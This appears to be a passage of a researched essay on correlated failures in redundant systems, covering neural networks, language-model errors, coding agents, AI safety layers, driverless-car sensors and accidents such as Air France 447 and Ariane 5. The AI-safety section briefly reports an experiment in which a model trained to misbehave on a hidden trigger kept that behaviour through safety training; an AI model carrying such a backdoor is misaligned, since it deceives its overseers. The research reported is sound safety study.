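|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same for both networks | 0.71 | 91% | 0.73–0.74 | 72% |
| Different | 0.57–0.58 | 90% | 0.65–0.66 | 66% |

Changing the networks' design or initial weights made almost no difference to the correlation between their errors. Even pairs trained on different letters had a correlation of about 0.58. Each network misread about 10% of letters, but when one misread a letter, the other also misread it about 62% of the time. A single network therefore failed only 1.6 times as often as the pair.

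The researchers then sorted the images into eight groups by how uncertain the networks were about them, as a rough measure of difficulty. If differences in difficulty cause the correlation, it should shrink within each group. For pairs trained on different images, it fell to about 0.25 in the most uncertain group, but it was close to 1 in the most confident group, where the two networks made nearly all the same mistakes. A backup that takes over only when the main network is unsure would not help with these shared mistakes.

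They also tried to train the networks to fail independently. Whenever one network made a mistake, an extra term in the training penalised the other for favouring the same wrong answer. A mild penalty lowered the correlation for letters to about 0.5 and raised the pair's combined accuracy by nearly one percentage point, to about 94.5%. A severe penalty brought the correlation below 0.3, but the networks' average accuracy fell from 91% to about 72%. With five networks and a strong penalty, the training lowered the correlation largely by making four of them less accurate. Those four dropped to between 39% and 73%, while the fifth stayed at 91%.

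Giving the networks different views worked better. Gottschalk and colleagues showed each of five networks three-dimensional models of handwritten digits from a different fixed angle, as a toy version of different sensors. The average correlation was about 0.25 without any special training. The individual networks were weaker here, with accuracies of 70–82%. At least three of the five were right on 82% of digits, compared with the 90% expected if they had failed independently.

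These were simple networks from 2021 with error rates far too high for a car, so the exact correlations do not carry over to a modern perception system. But the experiments show that training networks separately is not enough to justify assuming they fail independently, and they suggest that using different inputs helps more than using different designs.

### Language models

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots, come from many companies, and users often ask one model to check another. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of more than 350 models, mostly to multiple-choice questions. In one set of 71 models, when two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time. If they had chosen at random among the three wrong options, they would have matched 33% of the time.

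Models from the same company matched more often, and so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies and had different designs. Two models with no publicly stated connection, one from Google and one from a company called Writer, gave the same wrong answer on 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong.

Kim and colleagues measured how often two models give the same answer when both are wrong, not how often both are wrong, which the correlation formula needs. Their measure still matters for a voter, which can detect a fault if two failed channels give different answers. If the two give the same answer, they outvote a third channel that is right. Shared errors also go undetected when one model grades another. Kim and colleagues found that a model used as a judge overrated less accurate models because it marked their errors as correct whenever it would have made the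 same ones. The old idea of testing two programs by checking whether they agree also misses errors that both programs share.

Language models have also made it cheap to produce new versions of a program, so two studies from 2026 returned to N-version programming. In *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026) had twelve models solve 224 programming-contest problems in five programming languages. They discarded solutions that failed three basic tests and compared the rest in pairs. On ordinary inputs, 66% of pairs failed together significantly more often than expected by chance, compared with 72% on extreme inputs, such as the largest allowed values.

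Voting among three programs raised the share of problems solved without error from 88% to 90%, and voting among five raised it to 91%. The gain was less than half what independent programs would have delivered, and about a quarter when all the programs came from a single model. Changing the programming language helped a little, but changing the instructions to the model hardly helped, even when the researchers asked for unconventional solutions.

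More capable models had more distinctive failures in this study. This result and Kim and colleagues' apparently contrary one can both be true, because Nogueira and colleagues measured whether two programs fail on the same test, whereas Kim and colleagues measured whether two models that have already failed choose the same wrong answer. The tasks also differed, so neither result settles whether better models will become more independent.

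Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, repeated the 1986 experiment with AI agents that write and test code on their own. They gave the original specification to agents from five suppliers, running 23 models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4. Each model attempted the program once in Pascal, once in Python and once in Rust. Of the 69 attempts, 48 passed the 200-test screening and were then tested on a million random inputs.

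The agents did better than the students, and 27 of the 48 programs never failed. But two or more programs failed together on 429 inputs, when about 115 would be expected if they failed independently. Among the 13 Pascal programs alone, there were 155 times as many shared failures as expected. Across all 48 programs, 121 pairs failed on exactly the same inputs, and in 87 of those pairs the two programs were written by different agents.

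Most of these failures came from two of the 15 conditions, which test whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size. Many agents calculated the circle that passes through all three points, which can be much larger than the smallest circle that contains them when the points are almost in a line. The 1980s students were very different programmers from the agents, but they also went wrong mainly in a few geometric calculations, according to Ron and colleagues' summary of *Analysis of faults in an N-version software experiment* (Brilliant, Knight and Leveson, 1990).

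### Layers of AI safety measures

AI developers rely on a similar argument when they combine several safety measures in the hope that one will work if another fails, a strategy known as defence in depth. Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, ask whether the measures would fail under the same conditions. They imagine ten measures that each have a 10% chance of failing. If the failures are independent, the chance that all ten fail together is one in ten billion. If they are perfectly correlated, the chance is still 10%, and nine of the measures add nothing. Even a 1% chance of a condition that defeats all ten would make the chance of total failure at least 1%, just as shared causes set a minimum for hardware.

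Dung and Mai examine seven techniques for making AI systems behave as intended. In one, people rate a model's answers and developers train the model to give answers like those rated highly. In another, two AI systems argue opposite sides of a question before a human judge. A third alters a model's internal representation of concepts such as honesty. Dung and Mai consider seven general ways each technique might fail. One is that developers are unwilling to accept its cost or the loss of performance. Another is that AI capabilities suddenly jump beyond the level at which the technique works.

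They tentatively conclude that the techniques share many of these failure modes, though with notable variation. Nobody has measured the correlations, and their analysis is theoretical, so it cannot give a probability of joint failure. A 2024 experiment they cite provides some direct evidence of joint failure. Researchers trained a model to misbehave whenever a certain trigger appeared in its instructions, and three standard safety-training methods together failed to remove the behaviour.

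For research funding, Dung and Mai conclude that a less reliable technique can be worth more than a better one if its failures overlap less with those of the techniques already in use. The Littlewood–Miller formula supports this. A second technique that fails 20% of the time, independently of the first, misses one fifth of the first's failures. A second technique that fails 5% of the time overall, but half the time when the first has failed, misses half of them.

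### When several versions are worth the cost

The software engineer Les Hatton argued after the 1986 experiment that using several versions can be more reliable than using one, even if their failures are correlated. The available results support him, although the size of the gain varies greatly. The next table compares the average failure rate of one version with that of three versions under majority voting. The rates for Nogueira and colleagues are the share of problems on which at least one test failed, while the other rates are the share of individual inputs that failed.

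| Experiment | One version fails | Three versions fail | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knight and Leveson | 0.0007 | 0.00004 | 18-fold |
| NASA and four universities | 0.006 | 0.0002 | 30-fold |
| Earlier UCLA experiment | 0.27 | 0.20 | 1.4-fold |
| Ron and colleagues | 0.00039 | 0.00013 | 3-fold |
| Nogueira and colleagues | 0.12 | 0.10 | 1.2-fold |

An 18-fold reduction is a large gain, though the 27 students' programs would have achieved more than a 600-fold reduction if they had failed independently. In Ron and colleagues' experiment, where the gain was smaller, one bad program caused more than half of all the failures. Without it, the average failure rate of a single version drops from 0.00039 to 0.00017, not far above the 0.00013 for three versions voting together. So voting mainly protected against picking that program. This protection was useful because the program had passed the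 same 200 tests as the rest, but a longer test would also have exposed it.

Three versions cost roughly three times as much to write as one. Spending the same money on a single version is better if it reduces failures by more than voting would, which is probably the case when the program is still unreliable. In the earlier UCLA experiment, where versions failed on 27% of inputs, almost any debugging would have reduced failures by more than a factor of 1.4, though the test inputs may have been unusually hard. Debugging yields less as the remaining bugs become rarer, so a second or third version makes the most sense for a program that is already reliable.

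AI coding agents make it much cheaper to write extra versions of a program, but also cheaper to improve a single version. In the study by Nogueira and colleagues, the best model got 80% of its retained programs completely right, while the weakest models got less than 30% completely right. Switching from a weak model to a strong one helps far more than voting among programs from weak models.

A second version is also more useful if the system has a safe response to disagreement. The Gothenburg railway turned its signals red when its two programs disagreed, so it did not need a third program to determine which was right. Only errors that both programs agreed on could go undetected. A driverless car on a motorway has no such simple response.

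Neither voting nor ordinary testing deals well with the faults that versions share. Shimeall and Leveson compared the two approaches on eight versions of a program and found that extensive testing was unlikely to reveal the faults behind correlated failures. Knight and Leveson suggested that this may be because test designers overlook the same cases as programmers. Studying the hard parts of the problem directly may work better for such faults. In the experiment with coding agents, a sentence in the specification about circles around nearly straight lines of points, or a few tests of that case, might have prevented most of the shared failures.

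## Can different sensors cover for one another?

Gottschalk and colleagues found that neural networks shared fewer mistakes when each saw an object from a different angle. A driverless car can use more varied inputs, because its camera, lidar and radar measure different physical quantities. Its designers hope that if something hides an obstacle from one sensor, another will still detect it.

### What each sensor measures

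Of cameras, lidar and radar, only cameras can read a road sign or tell a red light from a green one, but software has to estimate distance from their images. Lidar measures distance directly and produces a cloud of points that traces the shape of everything around the car. Radar also measures speed but gives a much coarser picture. Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026), a post by the American robotaxi company, credits lidar with millimetre precision and radar with detecting objects through heavy rain, fog and dust that obscure cameras.

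| Condition | Camera | Lidar | Radar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Darkness | Poor | Good | Good |
| Low sun | Poor | Usually good | Good |
| Fog or dust | Poor | Fewer returns | Usually good |
| Heavy rain or snow | Poor | Fewer returns | Fewer returns when severe |
| Dirt or ice on the sensor | Blocked | Blocked | Weakened |

In darkness or against a low sun, lidar and radar can cover for the camera because both send out their own signal, but severe weather affects all three. *RAF* (2026), a paper on detecting objects in bad weather, shows that lidar and radar both receive fewer reflections in such conditions, often only a few points from an object's surface. Slush thrown up by a lorry can coat every sensor on the front of a car within a second.

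Even in everyday driving data, the roles of camera and lidar are less distinct than designers tend to assume. Cao, Jaber and colleagues (2026), in *Mining Cross-Modal Perception Gaps in Autonomous Driving*, labelled about 400,000 objects in three public datasets according to whether the camera, the lidar or both had detected them. The camera alone detected 16.8% of traffic cones but only 2.9% of trucks, whatever the distance. Camera-only detections were most common between 10 and 30 metres, a range that designers usually leave to lidar. Detection depended much more on lidar behind the car than in front. An object that only one sensor detects has no backup, even when both sensors are working.

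### What the sensors share

The sensors' readings also depend on equipment and software that the sensors have in common:

- The mounting. A single roof rack may hold several sensors, and one knock can move them all.
- The clock. Software matches camera images to lidar scans by time. At 30 metres per second, an error of 50 milliseconds shifts a stationary object by 1.5 metres.
- The calibration, which is the record of where each sensor sits and which way it points. If a camera has twisted by one degree, an object 50 metres away appears about 0.9 metres to one side, which is more than the width of a person.
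- The map. Waymo treats its detailed maps as one more input, useful in poor visibility. An outdated map can mislead the software about the readings from every sensor.
- The fusion software, which combines the readings into one list of objects.
- The tracker, which links an object's positions over time to work out where it is heading.

*SARFusion* (2026) lists bad weather, spatial misalignment and inconsistent timing among the things that can severely degrade multi-sensor detectors. Misalignment can cause errors even when each sensor is working perfectly. If two sensors place the same pedestrian in different positions, the fusion software may list two pedestrians or discard a correct reading as an error.

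Shared parts set a minimum failure rate, just as shared causes do in the beta-factor model. If the sensors share a tracker that loses one obstacle in 10,000, the car will miss at least that many, even if five sensors detect every obstacle.

### The voter's dilemma

When two sensors disagree, the fusion software has to choose between their readings. Suppose a camera and a radar make independent errors, and each misses 2% of obstacles and detects an obstacle that isn't there in one of every 10,000 checks of an empty road. Over some distance, the car meets 1,000 obstacles and checks an empty road a million times.

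| Rule | Obstacles missed | Phantoms braked for |
|---|---|---|
| Use one sensor only | 20 | 100 |
| Brake if either sensor reports an obstacle | 0.4 | 200 |
| Brake only if both report it | 40 | 0.01 |

If the car brakes when either sensor reports an obstacle, it misses almost none, but it brakes for phantom obstacles twice as often as it would with one sensor, and the driver behind may run into it. If it brakes only when both sensors report an obstacle, it stops braking for phantoms but misses twice as many real obstacles as it would with one sensor.

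Suppose that in fog the camera misses half of all obstacles while the radar still misses 2%. Out of 1,000 obstacles, a car that brakes on either report misses 10, and a car that requires agreement misses 510. Requiring agreement makes the car slightly worse at detecting obstacles than its worst sensor. Braking on either report has the same weakness with false detections. If snowflakes make a lidar report objects that are not there, the car brakes for all of them.

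A better voter accounts for how reliable each sensor currently is. Suppose the radar reports an obstacle and the camera does not. In clear weather this happens with about 20 of the 1,000 real obstacles and with 100 phantoms, so the obstacle is real about 16% of the time. In fog it happens with 490 real obstacles and the same 100 phantoms, so the obstacle is real about 83% of the time. The software therefore has to detect fog to respond correctly to this pair of readings. The car can also slow gently for a doubtful report and brake hard only for a confirmed one.

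### Accidents with redundant sensors

Air France 447, an Airbus A330 flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris in June 2009, measured its airspeed with three Pitot probes, tubes that face into the airflow and measure its pressure. *Final Report On the accident on 1st June 2009* (2012), by the French air accident investigators (BEA), describes three independent speed-measuring systems. Each had its own probe and computer, and a separate unit controlled the heating of each probe. The flight-control computers normally used the middle of the three speeds. If one speed differed too much from the other two, the computers rejected it and averaged the rest. If the remaining two then disagreed, the computers rejected both.

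At high altitude, ice crystals can collect inside a probe faster than its heater melts them. The conditions can then exceed those the manufacturer qualified the probe for. BEA concluded that crystals had probably obstructed the probes of Air France 447. In BEA's worked example for this type of aircraft, a blocked probe makes the displayed speed fall from 272 knots to 97.

The voter worked as designed. The flight-control system rejected the unreliable air data, according to Flight Safety Foundation, a non-profit organisation. But all three probes were vulnerable to the same ice, so the computers had no reliable airspeed. The autopilot disconnected, and the copilots made inappropriate control inputs and did not recognise that the aircraft had stalled. The aircraft hit the sea less than four and a half minutes after the airspeed readings became unreliable, killing all 228 people on board. Such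 blockages usually clear within a minute or two, so the accident required the crew's mistakes as well as the ice.

The aircraft could also measure speed with its inertial units, which calculate ground speed from the aircraft's own motion and are not affected by ice in a probe. In BEA's example, the computers subtract the false airspeed from the ground speed and get a tailwind of 249 knots, when the real wind is a 30-knot headwind. A check for impossible winds could have shown that the airspeed was wrong, although ground speed cannot replace airspeed when the wind is unknown.

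Disagreement between the sensors on Air France 447 revealed the fault, but on XL Airways 888T, an Airbus A320 that crashed near Perpignan in November 2008, two failed sensors agreed. The aircraft had three angle-of-attack sensors, which measure the angle at which air meets the wing and help the computers prevent a stall. Flight Safety Foundation reports that workers rinsed the aircraft without shielding these sensors properly, and that water entered at least two of them and later froze. BEA found that sensors 1 and 2 stopped moving in level flight. Code7700, a website for professional pilots, gives their positions as 4.2 and 3.8 degrees, which are close to each other and normal for cruising, and the crew did not notice that the sensors were stuck.

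The pilots then slowed the aircraft to test its low-speed handling. According to *A320, vicinity Perpignan France, 2008*, the two blocked sensors had made the stall protection inoperative, and the crew lost control. If a voting system takes the middle of three readings, two sensors stuck at 3.8 and 4.2 degrees keep the result at 4.2 however far the third reading rises. If it rejects the reading that differs most, it rejects the only working sensor. Voting among three sensors protects against one fault, or against two that produce different readings, but here one careless rinse caused two matching faults.

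A voter can also reject a correct reading because it conflicts with the system's own expectations. In April 2023 the Japanese company ispace tried to land its Hakuto-R spacecraft on the Moon. According to SpaceNews, the lander's software compared altitude readings from a laser rangefinder with its own estimate. ispace's *Landing Anomaly Identified for Future Mission Improvements* (2023) reports that the measured altitude jumped when the craft passed over the rim of a crater, a cliff about 3 kilometres high. The software treated the jump as a sensor fault and ignored the sensor from then on. It later estimated the altitude as zero when the lander was still about 5 kilometres up. The craft continued to descend slowly until it ran out of fuel, and then fell.

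Engineers had added this filter to protect the lander against a faulty sensor. The filter relied on an expectation that did not fit the terrain, partly because ispace had changed the landing site after its main design review and had not adequately simulated the new route. A filter that accepted the sensor again after a series of consistent readings might have saved the lander. The company probably lost its second lander too, in June 2025. Its investigators identified problems with that craft's speed and with an altitude sensor, according to Scientific American's *A Japanese Spacecraft Has Crash-Landed on the Moon*.

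In March 2018, an Uber test car in Tempe, Arizona, struck and killed Elaine Herzberg, who was wheeling a bicycle across the road. The National Transportation Safety Board published its official report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian*, in 2019. The car's sensors worked, but the software that processed their data failed. The car carried radar, lidar and a camera. The radar detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact, according to *Blind Spot*, an article about the investigation, and the lidar detected her soon afterwards.

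IEEE Spectrum's *NTSB Investigation Into Deadly Uber Self-Driving Car Crash Reveals Lax Attitude* explains that the Uber car's software could not classify anyone as a pedestrian unless they were near a crosswalk. Instead, it switched between classifying the woman crossing the road as a "vehicle", a "bicycle" and an "unknown object". When it classified her as a vehicle or bicycle, it assumed she was travelling along the neighbouring lane. Each time the classification changed, the tracker discarded her earlier positions, so it could not work out that she was crossing. WUNC's *Feds Say Self-Driving Uber SUV Did Not Recognize Jaywalking Pedestrian* (2019) reports that the system identified a bicycle moving into the car's path only 1.2 seconds before the crash.

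The car was travelling at 39 miles an hour when it hit the pedestrian. At that speed it covers nearly 100 metres in 5.6 seconds, more than four times the distance it needs to stop under hard braking, and about 21 metres in 1.2 seconds, roughly the whole braking distance. A fourth sensor would have sent one more correct detection to the same tracker. The human backup also failed. The NTSB determined that the probable cause was the operator's failure to watch the road because she was distracted by her phone, and it listed Uber's inadequate assessment of safety risks among the contributing factors.

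### Tests with missing sensors and bad weather

Researchers usually compare perception systems by mean average precision (mAP), a score from 0 to 100% that reflects how many objects of each type a detector finds and how many of its detections are false. To see how well one sensor covers for another, they remove either the camera or the lidar data from a detector that fuses both.

*MambaFusion* (2026) describes a detector whose developers randomly withheld a sensor's data during training. Without cameras, the detector kept 85.2% of its full score, and without lidar it kept 67.3%. Adding cameras to lidar therefore raised the score by 17%, and adding lidar to cameras raised it by 49%. These gains may overstate the benefit of fusion, because a detector built for lidar alone might do better than a fused detector that has lost its cameras.

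Other detectors fail far more sharply. *ModalPatch* (2026) tested two fused detectors, UniBEV and CMT, with only one kind of sensor left:

| Detector | mAP with lidar only | mAP with cameras only |
|---|---|---|
| UniBEV | 58.2% | 35.0% |
| CMT | 60.0% | 0.3% |

CMT is the better of the two with lidar alone, but with cameras alone it detects almost nothing. A car that used it would have two kinds of sensor but still depend entirely on lidar. UniBEV shows that the cameras supply enough information for useful detection, but CMT could not use it without lidar in this test. *Reliability-Driven LiDAR-Camera Fusion for Robust 3D Object Detection* (2025) describes the same dependence in other detectors, which use lidar to propose where objects might be and camera images only as extra evidence, so they have few locations to check when lidar fails.

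This weakness probably comes more from training than from fusion itself. *SARFusion* notes that CMT's developers offered a form of training that masks one sensor's data to prepare the detector for losing that sensor. A version trained that way may do much better than the one in the table. Changes to the design can also help. *SB-BEVFusion* (2026) proposes a detector that skips the fusion step when one sensor is missing and passes on the other's data unchanged. *ModalPatch* fills gaps with information from earlier moments. With one sensor gone and half of the other's data missing, this raised UniBEV's score by about 13 points when the remaining sensor was lidar and 11 when it was cameras.

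Bad weather is harder to handle than a missing sensor because sensors still send data in bad weather, and the software has to estimate how reliable that data is. *RAF* added a camera to existing detectors that combined lidar and radar. The camera improved detection in normal weather, but in bad weather it helped little and sometimes made the results worse. Training on more weather data does not necessarily solve this problem. *AW-MoE* (2026) found that a single model trained on mixed weather performed unstably, because changes that improved it in one kind of weather made it worse in another.

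Cao and colleagues gave four existing detectors a map of which sensor tends to be reliable for which objects and positions. This took only two to three hours on a graphics processor, but the largest improvement was 1.3 points of mAP, which is small compared with the losses from removing a sensor. All these scores are averages over many objects, so they do not show whether the missed objects were distant parked cars or pedestrians just ahead.

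### Cameras alone or several kinds of sensor?

Tesla began to drop radar from its cars in mid-2021 and now relies on cameras for driving. Its chief executive, Elon Musk, argued in August 2025 that lidar and radar reduce safety because of "sensor contention", asking, "If lidars/radars disagree with cameras, which one wins?" (Electrek, 2025). The voter's dilemma shows that this is a real problem, and the *RAF* results show that an extra sensor can make detection worse. People also drive with little more than their eyes. Asterisk's *Seeing Like a Sedan* notes that cameras are cheaper than lidar, which matters because a robotaxi company serving the whole American market would need millions of vehicles.

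Musk also said that sensor contention was why Waymo's cars could not drive on highways. Futurism pointed out that Waymo had been testing them on highways in Phoenix since 2024, with an employee behind the wheel. By February 2026, the company was reporting driverless service on a growing network of freeways (Waymo, 2026).

Removing a sensor ends the disagreement but also removes the evidence that something is wrong. In the fog example, a camera alone misses 500 of 1,000 obstacles without warning, while even a crude voter that brakes when either sensor reports an obstacle misses 10. Software that can detect when an extra sensor is unreliable can ignore it, so the case for removing the sensor depends on how badly the software estimates its reliability. A camera-only system has to make a similar estimate, because it must detect that an image is poor from the image alone.

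The American road-safety regulator, NHTSA, is investigating whether Tesla's Full Self-Driving fails to detect when poor visibility has degraded its cameras and fails to warn the driver. The engineering analysis covers about 3.2 million vehicles with the system, which assists drivers but requires them to stay attentive (NHTSA, 2026). NHTSA has linked nine crashes to the problem, one of them fatal, and Just Auto reports that it is reviewing six more. These remain suspicions, and the cases do not show how often radar or lidar would have prevented a crash.

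TechRadar's *Waymo CEO says camera-only self-driving systems can’t support fully autonomous driving systems* reports the views of Waymo's co-chief executive, Dmitri Dolgov. He accepts that cameras may be enough to roughly match a human driver or to build an assistance product, but argues that with weak sensors, safety stops improving too early for a car with no driver. He described a Waymo that used its other sensors to drive back to the depot after its wipers caught a tree branch that covered a camera. This is a good example of one sensor covering for another, though Waymo has an interest in the outcome.

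The companies' driving records cannot settle the dispute. TechRadar reports that Waymo's cars have driven about 220 million miles without a human driver, and Tesla's 380,000. It also repeats a claim, based on Waymo's own figures, that Waymo's cars are 17 times safer than human drivers. But the two companies' cars also differ in their software, their maps and the places where they drive, so a better record for Waymo would not show how much lidar and radar contributed. Tesla would also need 275 million driverless miles without a death, roughly 700 times its current total, to show that its cars are no deadlier than human drivers.

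## How do interdependencies defeat backup systems?

Redundant channels need extra parts to coordinate them, such as voters, monitors and switches. These parts can fail too, and they link channels that would otherwise be separate. In the Hakuto-R lander, for example, a filter meant to guard against a faulty altitude sensor rejected a working one. Sociologists and engineers have argued since the 1980s about how much such links limit the safety of complicated machines.

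### Normal accidents

Charles Perrow, a sociologist at Yale University, developed his theory after the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in 1979. The pumps that fed water to the steam generators stopped. Backup pumps started automatically, but maintenance staff had left the valves in their pipes closed. Pressure in the reactor rose until a relief valve opened and stuck. The operators believed this valve had shut because a light in the control room showed that it had been sent a signal to close. Cooling water escaped for more than two hours. Another instrument seemed to show that the reactor had plenty of water, so the operators cut back the emergency supply.

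In *Normal Accidents* (1984), Perrow traced accidents caused by combinations of small failures to two properties of a system. One is interactive complexity, where parts affect each other in ways that designers did not plan and operators cannot easily see. The other is tight coupling, where each event quickly leads to the next, with little slack in which to stop or improvise. A university is complex but loosely coupled, so a mistake in one department rarely brings down another. Perrow argued that in a system with both properties, such as a nuclear plant, small failures will sooner or later combine into an accident however careful the staff are. He called these accidents "normal" because they follow from the design, not because they happen often.

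On this view, a backup can make matters worse because it adds parts that can interact. The designers of the Fermi 1 reactor near Detroit added metal plates late in the project as a safety measure. In 1966 the plates broke loose and blocked the flow of coolant, and part of the fuel melted.

A driverless car is tightly coupled too, since its software goes from an image to a braking command in a fraction of a second. The Uber car in Tempe also had a hidden interaction, because the tracker discarded the pedestrian's earlier positions each time the software reclassified her.

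### Accidents without a broken part

Nancy Leveson argues that an accident can happen even if no component fails. One of her examples is NASA's Mars Polar Lander, which disappeared during its descent in 1999. According to the most likely explanation, the landing legs jolted as they unfolded, and their sensors registered the jolt as contact with the ground. The software stored that signal and acted on it when it began checking for touchdown about 40 metres up, switching off the engines. The sensors were working normally, and the software met its written requirements. More leg sensors would not have helped, because they would have registered the same jolt.

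In *Engineering a Safer World* (2011), Leveson treats safety as a control problem. A safe system stays within constraints, such as "the engines must run until the legs touch the ground", and an accident happens when nothing enforces them. Each controller, whether a person or a program, acts on its own model of the situation. In the lander's model, the craft had landed. Engineers now analyze hazards in driverless cars with a method based on this theory.

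In a 2009 paper, Leveson and three colleagues criticised both Perrow and his opponents for treating safety and reliability as the same thing. Their argument shows that redundancy protects against only some accidents, whereas Perrow's implies that it can cause accidents.

### How extra protection can add risk

Scott Sagan, a political scientist at Stanford University, worked out Perrow's suspicion in more detail. His paper *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004) gives three ways extra protection can backfire.

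An added component can itself cause the accident. Suppose an aircraft can fly on any one of its engines, each engine fails on one flight in 10,000, and one engine failure in 1,000 is an explosion that destroys the aircraft. With one engine, the aircraft crashes about once in 10,000 flights. With two, 100 million flights produce one crash from both engines failing together and 20 from explosions, which cuts the risk almost 500-fold. A third engine almost eliminates the joint failures but raises the number of explosions to 30, so the risk increases by more than 40%.

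Sagan's other two mechanisms depend on how people respond to redundancy. Someone who knows a colleague will check the work may check it less carefully. People may also take more risks because they feel protected. Each joint in the space shuttle's boosters had a second rubber O-ring behind the first. Hot gas damaged the first ring on several flights, and NASA kept flying partly because it trusted the second. On a cold morning in January 1986, both rings in one joint failed to seal, and *Challenger* was lost.

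In *When Failure Is an Option* (2009), sociologist John Downer argued that aviation regulators rely on redundancy to calculate levels of reliability that no test could demonstrate, and that these calculations leave out many of the links between redundant channels. Channels can be linked by being physically close together. In 1989, the tail engine of United Airlines Flight 232 burst, and the debris cut the lines of all three hydraulic systems. Downer also pointed out that the parts that detect failures and switch between channels are critical themselves. Engineers cannot give every one of them a backup, since each backup would need managing too.

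### The reply from aircraft carriers and airlines

Researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, studied organisations that seemed to contradict Perrow. On an aircraft carrier, crews launch and land jets within minutes of each other on a crowded deck full of fuel and weapons. *The Self-Designing High-Reliability Organization* (Rochlin, La Porte and Roberts, 1987) credits their good record to constant training, to several people watching the same operation, and to rules that let even junior sailors halt a landing. Much of this is redundancy, but it comes from people who can notice problems and improvise.

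Sagan tested the two theories on the American nuclear arsenal in *The Limits of Safety* (1993). He found more false warnings and close calls than the Berkeley group's view would suggest, which he took as support for Perrow. But none of them led to an accidental nuclear explosion or a war, so the Berkeley group can also cite the record as support. Andrew Hopkins, a sociologist who studies industrial disasters, pointed out in 1999 that Perrow gave no clear way to measure complexity or coupling, so an analyst can always decide after an accident that the system had both.

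Commercial aviation is the hardest case to explain if redundancy usually does more harm than good. Airliners are complex, tightly coupled and full of redundancy, yet Barnett and Reig Torra (2024) put the risk of death at one in 13.7 million passenger boardings for 2018–2022, down from one in 350,000 for 1968–1977.

Downer accepts the safety record but, in *Rational Accidents* (2024), credits it to manufacturers learning from decades of crashes and incidents what their calculations had missed. He argues that they could apply those lessons because they changed their designs slowly. On this account, redundancy works well in a mature design whose hidden interdependencies have already caused trouble. Driverless cars accumulate miles quickly, but their makers also change the software often, so some of those miles were always driven on older versions.

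### When the backup does not take over

Even a healthy standby is useless if the system does not switch to it. Let each of two units, a primary and a standby, fail with probability *p*, and let *c* be the fault coverage. The system can then fail in two ways:

- The primary fails and the switch goes wrong, with probability *p*(1 − *c*).
- The primary fails, the switch works and the standby fails as well, with probability *cp*².

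The total is

*p*(1 − *c*) + *cp*².

With *p* = 0.001 and *c* = 0.99, the first term is ten in a million and the second is about one in a million. The total is about 11 times the ideal figure of one in a million, even though the switch works 99% of the time and the units fail independently.

| Fault coverage *c* | System fails, per million | Gain over one unit |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1,000 |
| 0.999 | 2 | 500 |
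| 0.99 | 11 | 91 |
| 0.9 | 101 | 9.9 |
| 0.5 | 500 | 2 |

The gains for *c* = 0.99 and 0.9 are about the same as those for failure correlations of 0.01 and 0.1, because a missed switch acts like a shared cause and sets the same kind of minimum. A second standby with the same coverage would lower the figure in the third row only from 11 to 10 in a million, while raising the coverage to 0.999 would lower it to 2.

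Coverage, the share of failures a system detects and handles, depends on how a unit fails. A computer that goes silent is easy to detect, but perception software that misses a pedestrian still produces a normal-looking list of objects. Suppose 90% of failures are silent and the system handles 99.9% of those, while the other 10% produce wrong output and the system catches only half. Average coverage is then about 0.95, and the system fails about 52 times as often as it would with perfect coverage.

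The standby may also have failed already without anyone noticing. If it fails about once in 10,000 hours and mechanics test it every 1,000 hours, a fault goes undetected for 500 hours on average, so the standby is unavailable about 5% of the time. Testing it daily would cut this to about 0.1%.

### Ariane 5

The first Ariane 5 rocket broke up about 40 seconds after launch on 4 June 1996. The Ariane 5 Inquiry Board's *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996) traced the loss to the two inertial reference systems, units that measure the rocket's orientation and movement. They had identical hardware and software. One was active, and the other ran alongside it as a standby, ready for the main computer to switch to it.

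About 37 seconds into the flight, the software in each unit tried to convert a number linked to the rocket's horizontal speed into a 16-bit integer, which can't exceed 32,767. The number was too large, so the conversion caused an error. The specification required a unit to report any such error and then shut down its processor. The standby unit shut down first, and the active unit shut down 72 milliseconds later for the same reason, so the main computer had no working unit to switch to. It interpreted the active unit's diagnostic message as flight data and swung the engine nozzles as far as they would go. The rocket turned sharply into the airflow and began to break up, which triggered its self-destruct system.

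The calculation that caused the error served no purpose after liftoff. It aligned the units before launch, but it kept running for about 40 seconds of flight because this had helped the older Ariane 4 resume an interrupted countdown. Ariane 4 had used the feature once, in 1989. Ariane 5 did not need it, but the project kept the software unchanged because it had worked well. The new rocket gained horizontal speed much faster than the old one, so the calculated value went outside the range the programmers had considered safe.

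Engineers had several chances to catch the software error that shut down both of Ariane 5's inertial reference units. They had identified seven variables that could cause such an error but protected only four, partly to limit the load on the processor. The project's partners had agreed to leave Ariane 5's trajectory out of the units' specification, so nobody tested the units on it. The full flight simulations used software in place of the real units. The Ariane 5 Inquiry Board concluded that a ground test with simulated flight data would have exposed the problem.

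The designers made each unit shut down on any error because they expected random hardware faults. If a burst of radiation upsets one unit, stopping it is sensible, because the other is probably fine. But a software error affects both units, so the rule shut down two units whose hardware was working. Having a standby encouraged the designers to adopt this rule. Without one, they might have let a single unit carry on after an error and send its best estimate. ESA's *The Inquiry Board's Recommendations* includes an instruction that no sensor may stop sending its best available data.

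### A fleet with one set of software

Ariane 5 carried two copies of the same program, while a robotaxi company may run thousands of copies of its own. Its cars may all use the same software version and map, get updates from the same servers, and call the same remote-assistance centre. Sensors and computers that back each other up inside a car do not protect against a fault in something all the cars share.

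Suppose that each of 800 cars has a 1% chance of stalling each day. If the cars stall independently, about eight stall on a typical day, and more than 20 almost never do. If a shared fault stops the whole fleet on one day in 100, the average is still eight a day, but every few months all 800 cars block the streets together. Both fleets average the same number of stalls per car and per mile, so those averages can't be used to tell them apart.

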